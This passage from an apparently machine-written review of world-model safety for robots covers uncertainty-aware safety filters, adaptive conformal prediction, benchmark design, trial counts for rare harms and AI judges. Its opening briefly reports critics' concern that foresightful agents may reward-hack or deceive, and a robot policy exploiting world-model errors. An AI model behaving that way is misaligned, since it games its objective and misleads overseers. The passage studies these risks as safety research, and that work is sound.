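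The experiments support LeCun's view for narrow harms. A cost limit or a learned filter considerably reduced collisions and spills, and the agents could still do their tasks. But the agents were simple, the harms were easy to label, and none of the filters eliminated failures. These results are therefore only weak evidence about whether a guardrail would protect people from an agent that can plan for months.

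The evidence for the critics' strongest claims is also thin. Parmar's abstract describes experiments in which attackers tamper with a world model's inputs, but these don't test whether foresight increases reward hacking or deception. In World-VLA-Loop, a robot policy learned a useless movement because the world model mispredicted the movement's effect. This shows that optimisation can exploit weaknesses, but the weakness was in the predictions. The critics' argument is about agents that predict well and have the wrong objective.

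An experiment could test these views by giving one planner a series of increasingly accurate world models while keeping its guardrails fixed. Both sides would expect the harms that the guardrails cover to become less common as the model improves. Only the critics would expect an increase in harms that the guardrails leave out but that help the agent with its task.

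## Do agents notice when their world model is wrong?

The safety filter that kept Skittles in their bag learned what was dangerous from a world model's predictions, so it would also learn any mistakes in them. An agent that could tell when its world model was wrong could slow down or hand control to a more careful policy. Researchers have tried two main warning signals. One is disagreement among several predictors, which can appear before the agent acts but often stays low when the predictions are confidently wrong. The other is the gap between the model's predictions and the sensor readings that follow, which reveals many confident errors, but only after the agent has acted.

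### Separating randomness from ignorance

An agent can handle randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty) only by leaving a safety margin. If the uncertainty comes from gaps in its model (epistemic uncertainty), it can also avoid the situations affected by those gaps until it has learned more.

An ensemble (a group of separately trained models) can help distinguish randomness in the outcome from gaps in what the models have learned. Suppose one model predicts that a pushed glass will stop after 50 centimetres and another predicts 52. If both forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, they practically agree, but if the standard deviation is half a centimetre, they contradict each other and at least one is wrong.

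Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measure this kind of disagreement as

$$D = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\ln \int p(z)^2\,dz.$$

Here $p_k$ is the forecast of predictor $k$, and $H$ measures how spread out a forecast is. The first term is the spread of the pooled forecasts. The second is the average spread of the individual forecasts, which reflects randomness. Subtracting it leaves the disagreement, $D$. In the glass example, the forecasts are 2 centimetres apart in both cases, but $D$ is 0.005 for the vague forecasts and 0.675 for the precise ones, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two predictors.

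### Treating the unknown as dangerous

Seo and colleagues used this score to extend the Skittles filter, which two of them had helped to build. Their version, UNISafe, replaces the safety margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $u$ is the disagreement about the step that led to the present state, $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a scaling factor. The new margin is negative if something has visibly gone wrong or if the predictors disagree too much. The filter therefore steers the robot away from situations its world model doesn't understand in the same way that it steers away from spills.

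Seo and colleagues set the threshold using recordings from the same conditions as the world model's training data, but which it hasn't trained on. For each recording, they find a level that is higher than all but a small share of its disagreement scores. With 100 recordings and a 5% tolerance, the threshold would be the 96th lowest of these levels. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar ones, because there are no examples of those to calibrate on.

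UNISafe was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The results table covers 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, without subtracting randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
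| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Treating unfamiliar situations as failures, along with the known ones, cut the failure rate by a third. Subtracting randomness didn't reduce failures further, but it let the arm finish many more tasks. On a real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 attempts that had brought down a Jenga tower, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the older filter.

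UNISafe works well only if its threshold is set about right. In a simpler test, a simulated car had to avoid a region that never appeared in its training data. UNISafe recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3.

### Why the predictors can agree on a wrong answer

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting values. Those differences affect the predictions where the data are sparse, but the predictors converge where the data are plentiful. If the floor was dry in every training run, they will all predict how a robot moves on a dry floor. If somebody then mops the floor and the camera doesn't pick up the change, they will all make the same wrong prediction. The delivery company's models would have agreed for a similar reason.

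Long rollouts add another problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-style world models on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and gave each model an ensemble of five predictors. They started 50-step rollouts from the states where the predictors agreed most and least, then ran the same actions in the simulator to see where the body actually went.

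In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement between the predictors was high at first but soon fell to the same level as in rollouts from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. Berger and colleagues think the latent state drifts towards situations that are familiar from training, so the predictors agree even though the real body isn't in such a situation. The rollouts also predicted too much reward, perhaps because the most familiar situations were those in which the policy was doing well.

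The evidence for the drift comes mostly from two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, and Berger and colleagues call the drift an observation rather than a definitive finding. The evidence that disagreement falls while errors grow is stronger, because it comes from 500 rollouts per condition. However, the study covered only one family of latent models, and a model that predicted body positions directly became more uncertain as its errors grew.

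Seo and colleagues saw a similar failure when a simulated car drove into a region missing from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump out of the region to a safe place. UNISafe therefore scores the step into a predicted state, because the state itself may look ordinary. Its value function also keeps the lowest margin along a rollout, so an early alarm still counts if later steps look familiar. This doesn't help if the predictors agree from the start, because then there is no early alarm.

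### Adjusting caution after each error

An agent can also compare its predictions with what happens. The simplest approach, called conformal prediction, is to collect past prediction errors, find the level that 90% of them stay below, and expect the next error to stay below it. The 90% figure is reliable only if new errors resemble the old ones, and they may not when a robot moves onto a wet floor.

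Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by changing the level after every prediction. They tried the method on stock prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, where a fixed level failed. The rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + k(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of predictions the user allows to miss, and $\alpha_t$ is its working value at step $t$. The term $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the current level (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The step size $k$ controls how fast the method reacts. The method sets the next level so that a share $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of past errors fall below it.

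With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\alpha_t = 0.1$ and $k = 0.05$, a miss gives

$$0.1 + 0.05(0.1 - 1) = 0.055,$$

and a hit gives

$$0.1 + 0.05(0.1 - 0) = 0.105.$$

After a miss, the agent allows for errors up to the 94.5th percentile of those it has seen, instead of the 90th. This widens its uncertainty set, the range of outcomes it treats as possible. A hit instead lowers the percentile from the 90th to the 89.5th, so nine hits cancel one miss. Three misses in a row push $\alpha_t$ below zero, and the agent then treats every outcome as possible, so a fourth consecutive miss can't happen.

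A smaller step makes the set steadier but slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès used $k = 0.005$ for stock prices. With that step, it would take 23 misses in a row to push $\alpha_t$ below zero. The robot experiments below used $k = 0.05$.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ over time for any sequence of data. Their proof also limits misses in a short run. With the values above, at most $0.1T + 3$ misses can occur in $T$ steps, or 13 in the first 100.

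### Comparing one safety estimate with the next

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the rule to a filter's own safety estimates. Its method, ACoFi, estimates how safe an action is, lets the agent act, and estimates again using the next camera image. The error is the size of the drop if the second estimate is lower, and zero otherwise.

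Suppose the filter rated an action at 0.5 but the next image brings the estimate down to 0.3. The error is 0.2. ACoFi then demands a higher rating before it lets the agent's own policy act:

$$\text{threshold} = q + \gamma\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z),$$

where $q$ is the current level of past errors and $\epsilon$ is now the minimum safety value that the user wants. With $\gamma = 0.98$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a present margin of 0.4, the threshold is 0.106 when $q$ is zero and 0.306 when $q$ is 0.2.

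Huriot and colleagues tested the ACoFi filter in a Safety-Gymnasium task where a car drives to a series of goals among obstacles. With ACoFi set to a target miss rate of 10%, the car spent about 20 of its 1,000 steps in states rated unsafe, compared with 140 for a filter with a fixed threshold and 287 without a filter. But both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi.

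These results also depend on the estimates that ACoFi is supposed to check. A state counts as unsafe if the learned value function gives it a low value, whether or not the car hits anything. If the value function were wrong about an obstacle, the count would miss collisions with it, and ACoFi might not detect the error either.

### The slippery car

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a case in which the world model is wrong. They trained it on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An obstacle lay further along the car's path.

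The original filter, UNISafe and ACoFi all let the car collide. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the crash and was no different inside the zone from outside it. The predictors' training data included plenty of cars in those positions, always moving at normal speed.

ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Its value function was trained on a world model in which cars never slip, so it estimated safety at each new position as if the car could still turn away at normal speed. These estimates wrongly indicated that the car was getting safer, but they were consistent with each other, and ACoFi's error was zero because it compared one estimate with another.

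Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the predicted latent state directly with the one inferred from the next image:

1. The encoder turns the new image into a latent state, and the filter measures its distance from the predicted state.
2. The adaptive rule turns the distances so far into a radius, up to a fixed maximum.
3. The world model predicts where the next action would lead. The filter searches the latent states within the radius of that prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
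4. If that value is below the threshold, a safer policy takes over.

As an invented example, suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15. While predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the worst state within it has a value of 0.4, so the action goes ahead. After a few bad predictions, the radius grows to include a state with a value of 0.05, so the filter intervenes even though the predicted state still has a value of 0.5.

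In the slippery zone, the distance between predicted and observed states rose sharply. The radius grew, the lowest value fell, and the safer policy steered the car away in time. This single illustrative scenario shows how agreement and consistency can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Tests on robot arms

Cao and Bansal then compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They classed each attempt as a success, a failure (the vase fell) or an incompletion (neither). When the only errors were the world model's ordinary ones, their filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others.

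They also made the world model worse on purpose, by giving it delayed images or by doubling or halving the time each predicted step was meant to cover. Their filter then had the most successes and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original filter. UNISafe had even fewer failures but many incompletions, because it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar and the arm stalled. It was too cautious in this test, though it had not been cautious enough with the slippery car.

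The robot arm also left more tasks unfinished with Cao and Bansal's filter. They explain that the arm's usual policy had never learned to resume a task after an interruption. An unfinished task is much less serious than a broken vase, but a robot that often stops halfway is not very useful.

A real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recordings of 60 failed and 60 successful attempts with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. The recordings fell into three equal groups: ordinary throws, throws in which the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, and throws in which the world model received images 10 steps (about two-thirds of a second) late.

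All four filters prevented many of the ordinary failures. On the sudden jerks, Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe both did well, while ACoFi and the original filter prevented few failures. A violent jerk is unlike the training data, so UNISafe's predictors gave conflicting predictions about it. With delayed images, Cao and Bansal's filter still prevented many failures, twice as many as the next best filter. Each group had only 20 failed throws, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

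Replaying recordings is easier for a filter than controlling a live task because the recorded movements don't depend on what the filter has done. Cao and Bansal note that, for this reason, UNISafe didn't stall as it had in simulation. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but that was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

### What the guarantee covers

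Cao and Bansal's filter has a statistical guarantee on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. The guarantee has two parts because the adaptive rule sets the radius but the fixed maximum can cap it. In the tomato experiment, they allowed a 20% miss rate for the adaptive rule and 25% for the fixed maximum. The theorem then guarantees that in at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the radius on at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The simulated arm had stricter settings, and the corresponding figures were 95% of runs and 30% of steps.

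None of these percentages measures the chance of an accident. A prediction can be badly wrong without causing harm, as when a tomato bounces around inside the dustpan. The robot can also have an accident even when every error is within the radius, because the value function may be wrong about the states there or the safer policy may fail.

The guarantee also holds only on average over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as weaker than the usual guarantee. Three misses in 100 steps would be well within the limit even if all three came just as the car reached the obstacle.

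Cao and Bansal say that their method offers no formal guarantee of safety. Their theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the recordings used to set the maximum radius. The filter can break this assumption when it intervenes, because the robot then makes recovery movements that may not appear in those recordings.

### Where each signal works

| Method | What it compares | Works when | Fails when |
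|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Several predictors with one another | The situation or action is unlike the training data | A familiar-looking situation behaves differently |
| ACoFi | One safety estimate with the next | New images make the estimate drop | The estimates are wrong but consistent |
| Cao and Bansal's filter | The predicted state with the observed one | Prediction errors appear well before the danger | The first error is the accident, or the latent state leaves out the hazard |

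Mootz and colleagues found the last weakness in their maze, where the latent state didn't show where the block was. If neither the predicted state nor the observed one represents a hazard, comparing them can't reveal it. The encoder in Cao and Bansal's system also infers the present state from both the new image and the previous prediction, so a wrong prediction could pull the "observed" state towards itself and make the error look smaller than it is.

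A mismatch between prediction and observation also doesn't show whether the model or the sensor is wrong. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses a world model's surprise to reject readings from faulty sensors, and reports that this preserves performance in driving simulations. Rejecting readings is right when a camera is dirty, but on an icy road the agent could discard the evidence that it is sliding. Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more cautious whether the model or the sensor is wrong, which seems safer when the agent can't tell which it is.

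### Too late for the first mistake

A method that learns from prediction errors can't adapt until it has observed one. Suppose a car normally moves 1 metre per step but moves 1.5 metres on ice, and needs 6 metres to steer around an obstacle at that speed. If the ice begins 12 metres before the obstacle, the car observes its first error with 10.5 metres left and can still steer around the obstacle. If the ice begins 7 metres before the obstacle, the car has only 5.5 metres left when it observes the error, which is too late to avoid a collision.

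Some mistakes do harm before the agent can adjust. When a robot pushes a glass on a table that is wetter than its model assumes, the first large error may send the glass over the edge. A larger step size $k$ wouldn't help, because the rule changes the radius only after the error.

Starting cautiously gives some protection. Cao and Bansal's filter starts with the largest radius it allows, whereas ACoFi starts with no allowance for error. Huriot and colleagues advise that the first action ideally be safe. But the radius shrinks as accurate predictions accumulate, so a car that has driven for an hour on dry roads will have a smaller radius, and less protection, when it first meets ice than when it set off.

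UNISafe can act before the first mistake because its predictors can disagree about an action the robot hasn't taken yet. An agent could use disagreement to avoid unfamiliar situations and observed errors to correct itself in familiar ones. The remaining danger would be a situation that looks familiar but behaves differently and causes harm on the first step.

Drivers who suspect ice tap the brakes on a straight stretch before they reach a bend. A robot could similarly nudge the glass in the middle of the table before pushing it near the edge. The nudge would produce a harmless prediction error while the robot could still use it. None of the three methods includes such a test. They run their checks automatically at every step, so they don't rely on the agent to ask for a prediction, which language-model agents often failed to do. But chance still determines whether the first error is minor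 or breaks the glass.

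## How could grounded reasoning and risk awareness be measured?

A laboratory could run a few hundred trials per agent to test whether a world model gives agents grounded reasoning and risk awareness. The parts of such a test already exist, but no benchmark discussed here combines them. Showing that an agent almost never causes serious harm takes tens of thousands of trials, and neither simulators nor AI judges are reliable enough yet to replace real trials and human checks.

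### What existing benchmarks measure

*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots, simulated agents and world models. It classifies 113 as closed-loop, meaning an agent acts, the environment responds, and the benchmark scores the outcome. Another 43 score open-loop predictions, such as the quality of a generated video. Only 4, including World-in-World and WorldArena, turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result.

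To find out whether a world model helps, researchers would run a world-model agent and a direct policy, such as a VLA policy, on the same tasks. Jena and colleagues count 11 benchmarks that make this comparison explicitly, 11 that make it partially, and 138 that don't make it. They conclude that nobody can yet tell whether world models make better robots.

Even the count of 11 is probably too high. Jena and colleagues' written rule requires a benchmark to run both a VLA policy and a world-model policy under one protocol. But their examples include CoPhy (2019), CausalWorld (2020), and AGENT and BIB (both 2021), which came out before VLA policies were common. AGENT and BIB test whether a system can infer someone else's goals by watching, so they don't involve controlling a robot. The closed-loop count also looks too high, because it includes JRDB, which tests how well robots perceive people,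 and NAVSIM, whose simulation is "non-reactive" according to its title. Jena and colleagues also don't report checking whether different people would classify the same benchmark the same way. Explicit comparisons are clearly rare, but the exact figures are unreliable.

The catalogue lists nine benchmarks under counterfactual reasoning, so the claim that this ability is almost unmeasured also needs qualifying. Seven are open-loop, so they test whether a system can answer questions about altered events, but not whether it uses the answers when it acts.

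The survey also leaves out papers that introduce a model rather than a benchmark, though many contain relevant evidence. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, list more than 20 that report how well agents performed after training or planning with a world model. World-in-World also compared the same vision-language model with and without a world model. So there is more evidence than the catalogue suggests, although Yu and colleagues warn that many of these papers only partly isolate the world model's contribution. They also find that papers sometimes claim more than their tests support, for example by using realistic video as evidence that a model is useful for making decisions.

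### Four proposed metrics

Jena and colleagues propose four metrics for future benchmarks. The most useful is the advantage-of-prediction curve, which is the success rate of a world-model agent minus that of a matched direct policy, reported separately for each capability. Suppose a world model raises success from 60% to 75% on tasks with hidden objects but lowers it from 90% to 85% on simple ones. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented.) Reporting only the average gain of 5 points would hide both effects.

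The only condition Jena and colleagues give for two agents to be "matched" is that they run on the same tasks. They suggest starting with LIBERO and a similar set of simulated tasks called CALVIN. According to the safety survey by Wang and colleagues, researchers have since proposed a harder version of LIBERO, because the original's test scenes can be so similar to its training scenes that an agent may succeed by memorisation.

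The second metric, counterfactual accuracy, is success on tasks that require an agent to infer something hidden or hypothetical. This mixes two abilities, since remembering that a cup is behind a jug takes memory but no counterfactual reasoning. In WorldPrediction, one of the suggested tests, a system sees the start and end of an activity and chooses from several options the action that came between them. This multiple-choice format can't measure success at carrying out a task.

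The third is the prediction-to-action fidelity gap, which is the quality of a model's predictions minus its success when an agent acts on them. The subtraction makes little sense because the two have different units. If a model's videos score 80 out of 100 and the robot succeeds 45% of the time, the gap is 35, and making the videos worse without affecting the robot would shrink it. A more informative test would check, across many models, whether better predictions go with more successful actions, as WorldArena did.

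The last metric, contrast coverage, applies to benchmarks rather than agents. It is the share of capabilities for which a benchmark directly compares the two kinds of agent.

None of the four involves harm, uncertainty or excessive caution, so a robot could do well on all of them and still break more glasses than other robots.

### Four levels of safety evidence

Wang and colleagues' safety survey sorts evidence into four levels. Model-level evidence is about whether the world model's predictions and their stated uncertainty are correct. Planning-level evidence is about whether the agent ranks its options correctly, and behaviour-level evidence is about what happens when it acts. Operational evidence covers sustained use, including faults, recoveries and software updates.

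Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, as the example of a robot that carries glasses shows.

| Level | Good result | How the robot could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The predicted risk of a fall matches how often glasses fall | The planner gives falls too little weight |
| Planning | The robot ranks the safest route first | The arm starts to brake too late |
| Behaviour | No glass breaks in 500 test runs | A software update changes how the robot grips |
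| Operation | Accidents stay rare for a year in one restaurant | The next restaurant has wet floors |

An accurate world model does not guarantee better actions. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, agents could consult an exact copy of the environment, yet most of them acted no better. Safe behavior also does not show that the world model is accurate, since a speed cap or a separate safety filter can prevent accidents whatever the model predicts. Wang and colleagues therefore also record whether an experiment isolates the effect of the world model.

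At the operational level, timing matters. A monitor that detects every fault is no protection if its alarm comes too late for the robot to stop. Wang and colleagues want researchers to time the detection of a hazard, the intervention and the recovery separately. They found few studies that follow a system through repeated updates, even though a single update can change its predictions, its ranking of plans and its alarm thresholds at once.

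### A decisive test

Researchers could, for example, test whether a world model makes a kitchen robot reason better about risk. A convincing test would have five parts, each ruling out a different explanation for good results.

| Part of the test | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Matched agents with and without a world model | The robot did better because of more data, a bigger network or more computing time |
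| Paired changes to one causal variable | It has a fixed habit, such as always moving slowly |
| Hazards absent from training | It recognises only dangers that people have labelled |
| Risk estimates checked against outcomes | It is cautious without knowing how large the risk is |
| A count of needless refusals | It avoids accidents by doing nothing |

The test should compare agents that learn from the same recordings, use networks of similar size and have the same computing time for each decision. The first plans with a world model, and the second is a direct policy. The third uses the same planner as the first, but its rollouts come from a randomly chosen different scene. If the third does as well as the first, any advantage over the direct policy came from proposing and comparing several plans, not from accurate predictions. The planner should consult the model automatically, because Qian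 and colleagues' results depended on how agents got access to the simulator. Letting agents choose when to consult the model would be a separate condition.

**Paired changes.** A robot carries a glass across the same table twice, first when the table is dry and then when it is wet. Nothing else differs. The robot should move at normal speed on the dry table and slowly on the wet one, and it gets credit only if it does both. What-If World scored pairs of videos this way, but here researchers would score the robot's actions. A robot that always moves slowly would be right on every wet table but score zero on the pairs, and one that chose its speed by tossing a coin would score 25%. Other pairs should change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the tablecloth, to catch a robot that slows down whenever anything looks different.

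Researchers have to wet the table themselves, because people in old recordings might have behaved differently at wet and dry tables, as the delivery drivers did on ice. Yu and colleagues warn that when robots learn from videos of people, another learned component has to infer the motor commands, which the videos don't record. If the robot then fails, that component may be at fault, so the result applies to the whole system rather than to its world model.

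**New hazards.** A hazard can be new to a robot because it never saw the event in training, or because it saw the event but nobody labelled it as harmful. Everyday dangers such as broken glass are poor tests of either kind, because a model trained on internet data has probably come across them many times. Researchers could instead build a box whose lid springs open when the box tilts more than 30 degrees. In training, the robot handles empty boxes and sees the lids open, but gets no penalty. In the test, the box is full of beads, and the robot is told to deliver the contents intact past a low shelf. A robot that predicts the spill and connects it with the instruction will keep the box level.

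In a second version, the robot has never seen such a box. We can't expect it to foresee the spill, but it can recognise that it doesn't know how the box behaves. It might first tilt the box a little over a tray, or ask for help.

**Risk estimates.** Before each movement, the robot gives a probability of damage. The direct policy would need an extra output for this, trained on the same data. Researchers then compare the estimates with what happens, but comparing only the totals can be misleading. Suppose the robot makes 900 movements in the middle of the table, 9 of which cause damage, and 100 near the edge, 20 of which do. If it puts the risk of every movement at 2.9%, its estimates add up to the correct total of 29 accidents. But the actual rate is 1% in the middle and 20% near the edge, so the robot overestimates the risk in the middle and greatly underestimates it near the edge.

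The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, would barely reveal this problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for damage, 0 for none), so lower is better. The robot scores 0.028, and one whose estimates matched both true rates would score 0.025. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking estimates separately for each hazard. They also note that estimates can be accurate on average but wrong for the plans an agent selects. Researchers should check the selected plans separately, and carry out some of the rejected ones with plastic glasses to see whether rejecting them was right.

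A test of risk awareness should measure needless refusals as well as avoided dangers. Suppose researchers give two robots the same 80 safe tasks and 20 dangerous ones. Both robots refuse 16 of the dangerous tasks, but the first refuses only 4 of the safe ones, while the second refuses 64. The second robot refuses 80% of the tasks in each group, so its refusals show no ability to tell the groups apart. Stopping halfway, moving very slowly and handing the task to a person should also count as refusals. Wang and colleagues want safety and usefulness reported separately, since combining them requires an arbitrary choice of weights. HABIT, a driving benchmark they describe, records unnecessary braking as well as collisions.

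Such a test is practical if the harms are minor and fairly frequent. If one robot breaks 20% of the glasses and another breaks 10%, about 200 trials with each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The results would support the world model if the robot using it beat both the direct policy and the robot with mismatched rollouts on the pairs and the new hazards, without refusing more of the safe tasks. If it beat only the direct policy, its planning procedure would be the more likely explanation. If the robot predicted damage accurately but still caused it, researchers should look for the fault in how it scores plans.

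### Evidence from inside the model

Two robots can pass the same tests for different reasons. One may slow down on a wet table because it has learned that water makes glasses slide, and another because it has learned to slow down on anything shiny. Wetting a table also makes it shinier, so the paired test can't distinguish the two robots. Adding a dry, varnished table would distinguish them, but the test designers would have to think of including one.

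Researchers with access to the model can investigate this more directly. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect from the latent state whether the table is wet. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the planner may not use it. Researchers can then edit the latent state to represent a dry table, without changing the camera image, and see whether the predictions and the robot's speed change. Experimenters did something similar with the Othello-playing network's internal representation of the board. Wang and colleagues also treat probes as diagnostic and call for controlled interventions.

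Internal records can also help locate a fault. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the world model a fixed set of plans, then running the same plans in an independent simulator or a controlled test area. The results for three plans might be as follows.

| Plan | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

The planner picks A, although B would have succeeded twice as often. The selection regret is therefore 40 percentage points. The model overestimates the three plans' success rates by only 13 points on average, but it overestimates A's by 50. This is the model exploitation that Yu and colleagues want researchers to measure, and the average error largely hides it. The method also can't reveal a safe plan that nobody proposed.

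Internal evidence is especially useful for rare harms because researchers don't have to wait for an accident. If a robot's latent state leaves out a child's hand on the table, as it left out the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze, the robot can't react to the hand, even if it has completed many trials safely. Finding the hand in the latent state is weaker evidence that the robot will avoid it, because the robot may still hit a hand it represents.

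### How many trials rare harms require

Suppose a robot has an accident with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of no accidents in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95% upper bound on $p$ after $n$ accident-free trials, we find the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

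After 300 trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 accident-free trials. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks for one robot.

A robot that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail this test. Even a robot with a true accident rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an accident. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. After one accident, a robot would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further accidents, to support the same claim.

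Comparing two robots takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 trials with each robot. The decisive test therefore has to use frequent, minor harms. Good results on that test would make it more plausible that the world model also reduces rare, serious harms, but wouldn't prove it.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 1 kitchen in 100 has a slippery counter, where the robot breaks a glass in 1% of trials, and the robot never breaks one in any other kitchen. Its overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If researchers run all 30,000 trials in one randomly chosen kitchen, they have a 99% chance of seeing no accidents. With 100 trials in each of 300 kitchens, that chance falls to 15%. It falls to the 5% given by the formula only if every trial uses a different kitchen.

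The bound also covers only the conditions and the version of the robot that researchers tested. Zou gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have validated under certain assumptions about weather and sensors. Once the car is in use, someone or something must keep checking that those assumptions still hold. After a software update, the earlier trials apply to the new version only if the update didn't affect the relevant behaviour.

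### Whether simulated trials can supply the numbers

A simulator can run 30,000 trials quickly, but the result is a bound on accidents in the simulator. Suppose it reproduces a share $s$ of the accidents that would happen in reality. Then $n$ simulated trials without an accident give a bound of about

$$\frac{3}{sn}.$$

If the simulator shows only half of the real accidents, researchers need 60,000 trials instead of 30,000. If it never shows a certain kind of accident, $s$ is zero for that kind, and no number of trials will help.

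Researchers can estimate $s$ by replaying real accidents. If the simulator reproduces 18 of 20 accidents, they can be 95% confident that $s$ is at least 72%, and would then need about 42,000 simulated trials. The combined claim has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%, because either estimate could be wrong. It also assumes the 20 accidents are typical of the ones the robot might have, but the accidents that worry engineers most may be of kinds they have never recorded.

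A conventional physics simulator is a better candidate than a learned one for replaying an accident to test whether a repair prevents it, at least for rigid objects whose weight and friction engineers can measure. Wang and colleagues' review of world models as simulators finds that learned simulators still can't guarantee that physical laws hold or reproduce long sequences reliably. The same action can have different results at different times, which makes it hard to replay the accident and tell whether the repair worked.

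Simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur would save trials, but only where engineers already know what is dangerous. In the kitchen example, suppose they run 1,000 trials on slippery counters and 1,000 on ordinary ones, and see 10 accidents on the slippery counters and none on the others. Slippery counters make up 1% of kitchens, so they add about 1 in 10,000 to the overall accident rate, which the engineers can estimate from just those 1,000 trials. But 1,000 trials without an accident on ordinary counters only show that the rate there is below about 3 in 1,000. The upper bound for all kitchens is therefore at least 30 times the estimated rate. Bringing it close to that estimate would take tens of thousands of trials on ordinary counters, where engineers don't expect accidents.

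Simulated trials can reveal faults and show which conditions are worth testing in the real world. They can support a claim about a rare harm if real accidents of the same kind have confirmed that the simulator reproduces it. ProWorld's high correlation with real success rates isn't enough to support such a claim, because it concerned ordinary successes and failures.

### How far to trust AI judges

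Researchers have to determine whether each trial ended in damage, and with 30,000 trials, they will want an AI model to do it. The AI judge in What-If World agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another. That agreement is adequate for comparing averages, but it's weak evidence that a judge would detect rare accidents. If 1 trial in 10,000 ended in damage, a judge that always answered "no damage" would be right 99.99% of the time.

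Researchers need to know separately how often the judge misses an accident and how often it raises a false alarm. According to Yu and colleagues' survey, the paper on ProphRL, a method for training robots, reports the precision, recall and false-alarm rate of its AI judge, while World-VLA-Loop reports only the accuracy of its reward predictions.

Misses are a bigger problem than false alarms. If a judge wrongly reports damage in 1% of 30,000 trials, people can watch those 300 recordings and discard the false alarms. To find the accidents it missed, they would have to watch the other 29,700. Setting the judge to report anything doubtful is therefore sensible. Researchers can estimate its miss rate by staging accidents. If it detects all of 100 staged breakages, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3%, provided real breakages look like the staged ones.

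A judge can also bias a comparison if it makes different errors with different agents. Suppose a direct policy and a world-model planner each damage 20% of the glasses they handle. The direct policy drops them, and the judge detects 90% of the damaged glasses. The planner sets them down too hard, leaving fine cracks, and the judge detects only 60%. The recorded damage rates would be 18% and 12%, so the world model would appear to prevent a third of the damage when it prevents none. To catch this, researchers would have to inspect a random sample of glasses from both agents, including those the judge passed.

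Instruments are often better than judges at detecting harms that researchers can define in advance. A scale can detect spilled water and a force sensor can detect a hard impact, however the video looks. But an instrument detects only the harms that somebody thought to measure. An AI judge could notice that a robot has left a knife within a child's reach, even if nobody had listed that as a hazard.

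In their safety survey, Wang and colleagues point out that every source of verdicts has weaknesses. Instruments may miss delayed damage, people disagree, and AI judges may make the same errors as the system they are judging. They advise researchers to use more than one source and to report how much the conclusions change when the judge or its threshold changes.
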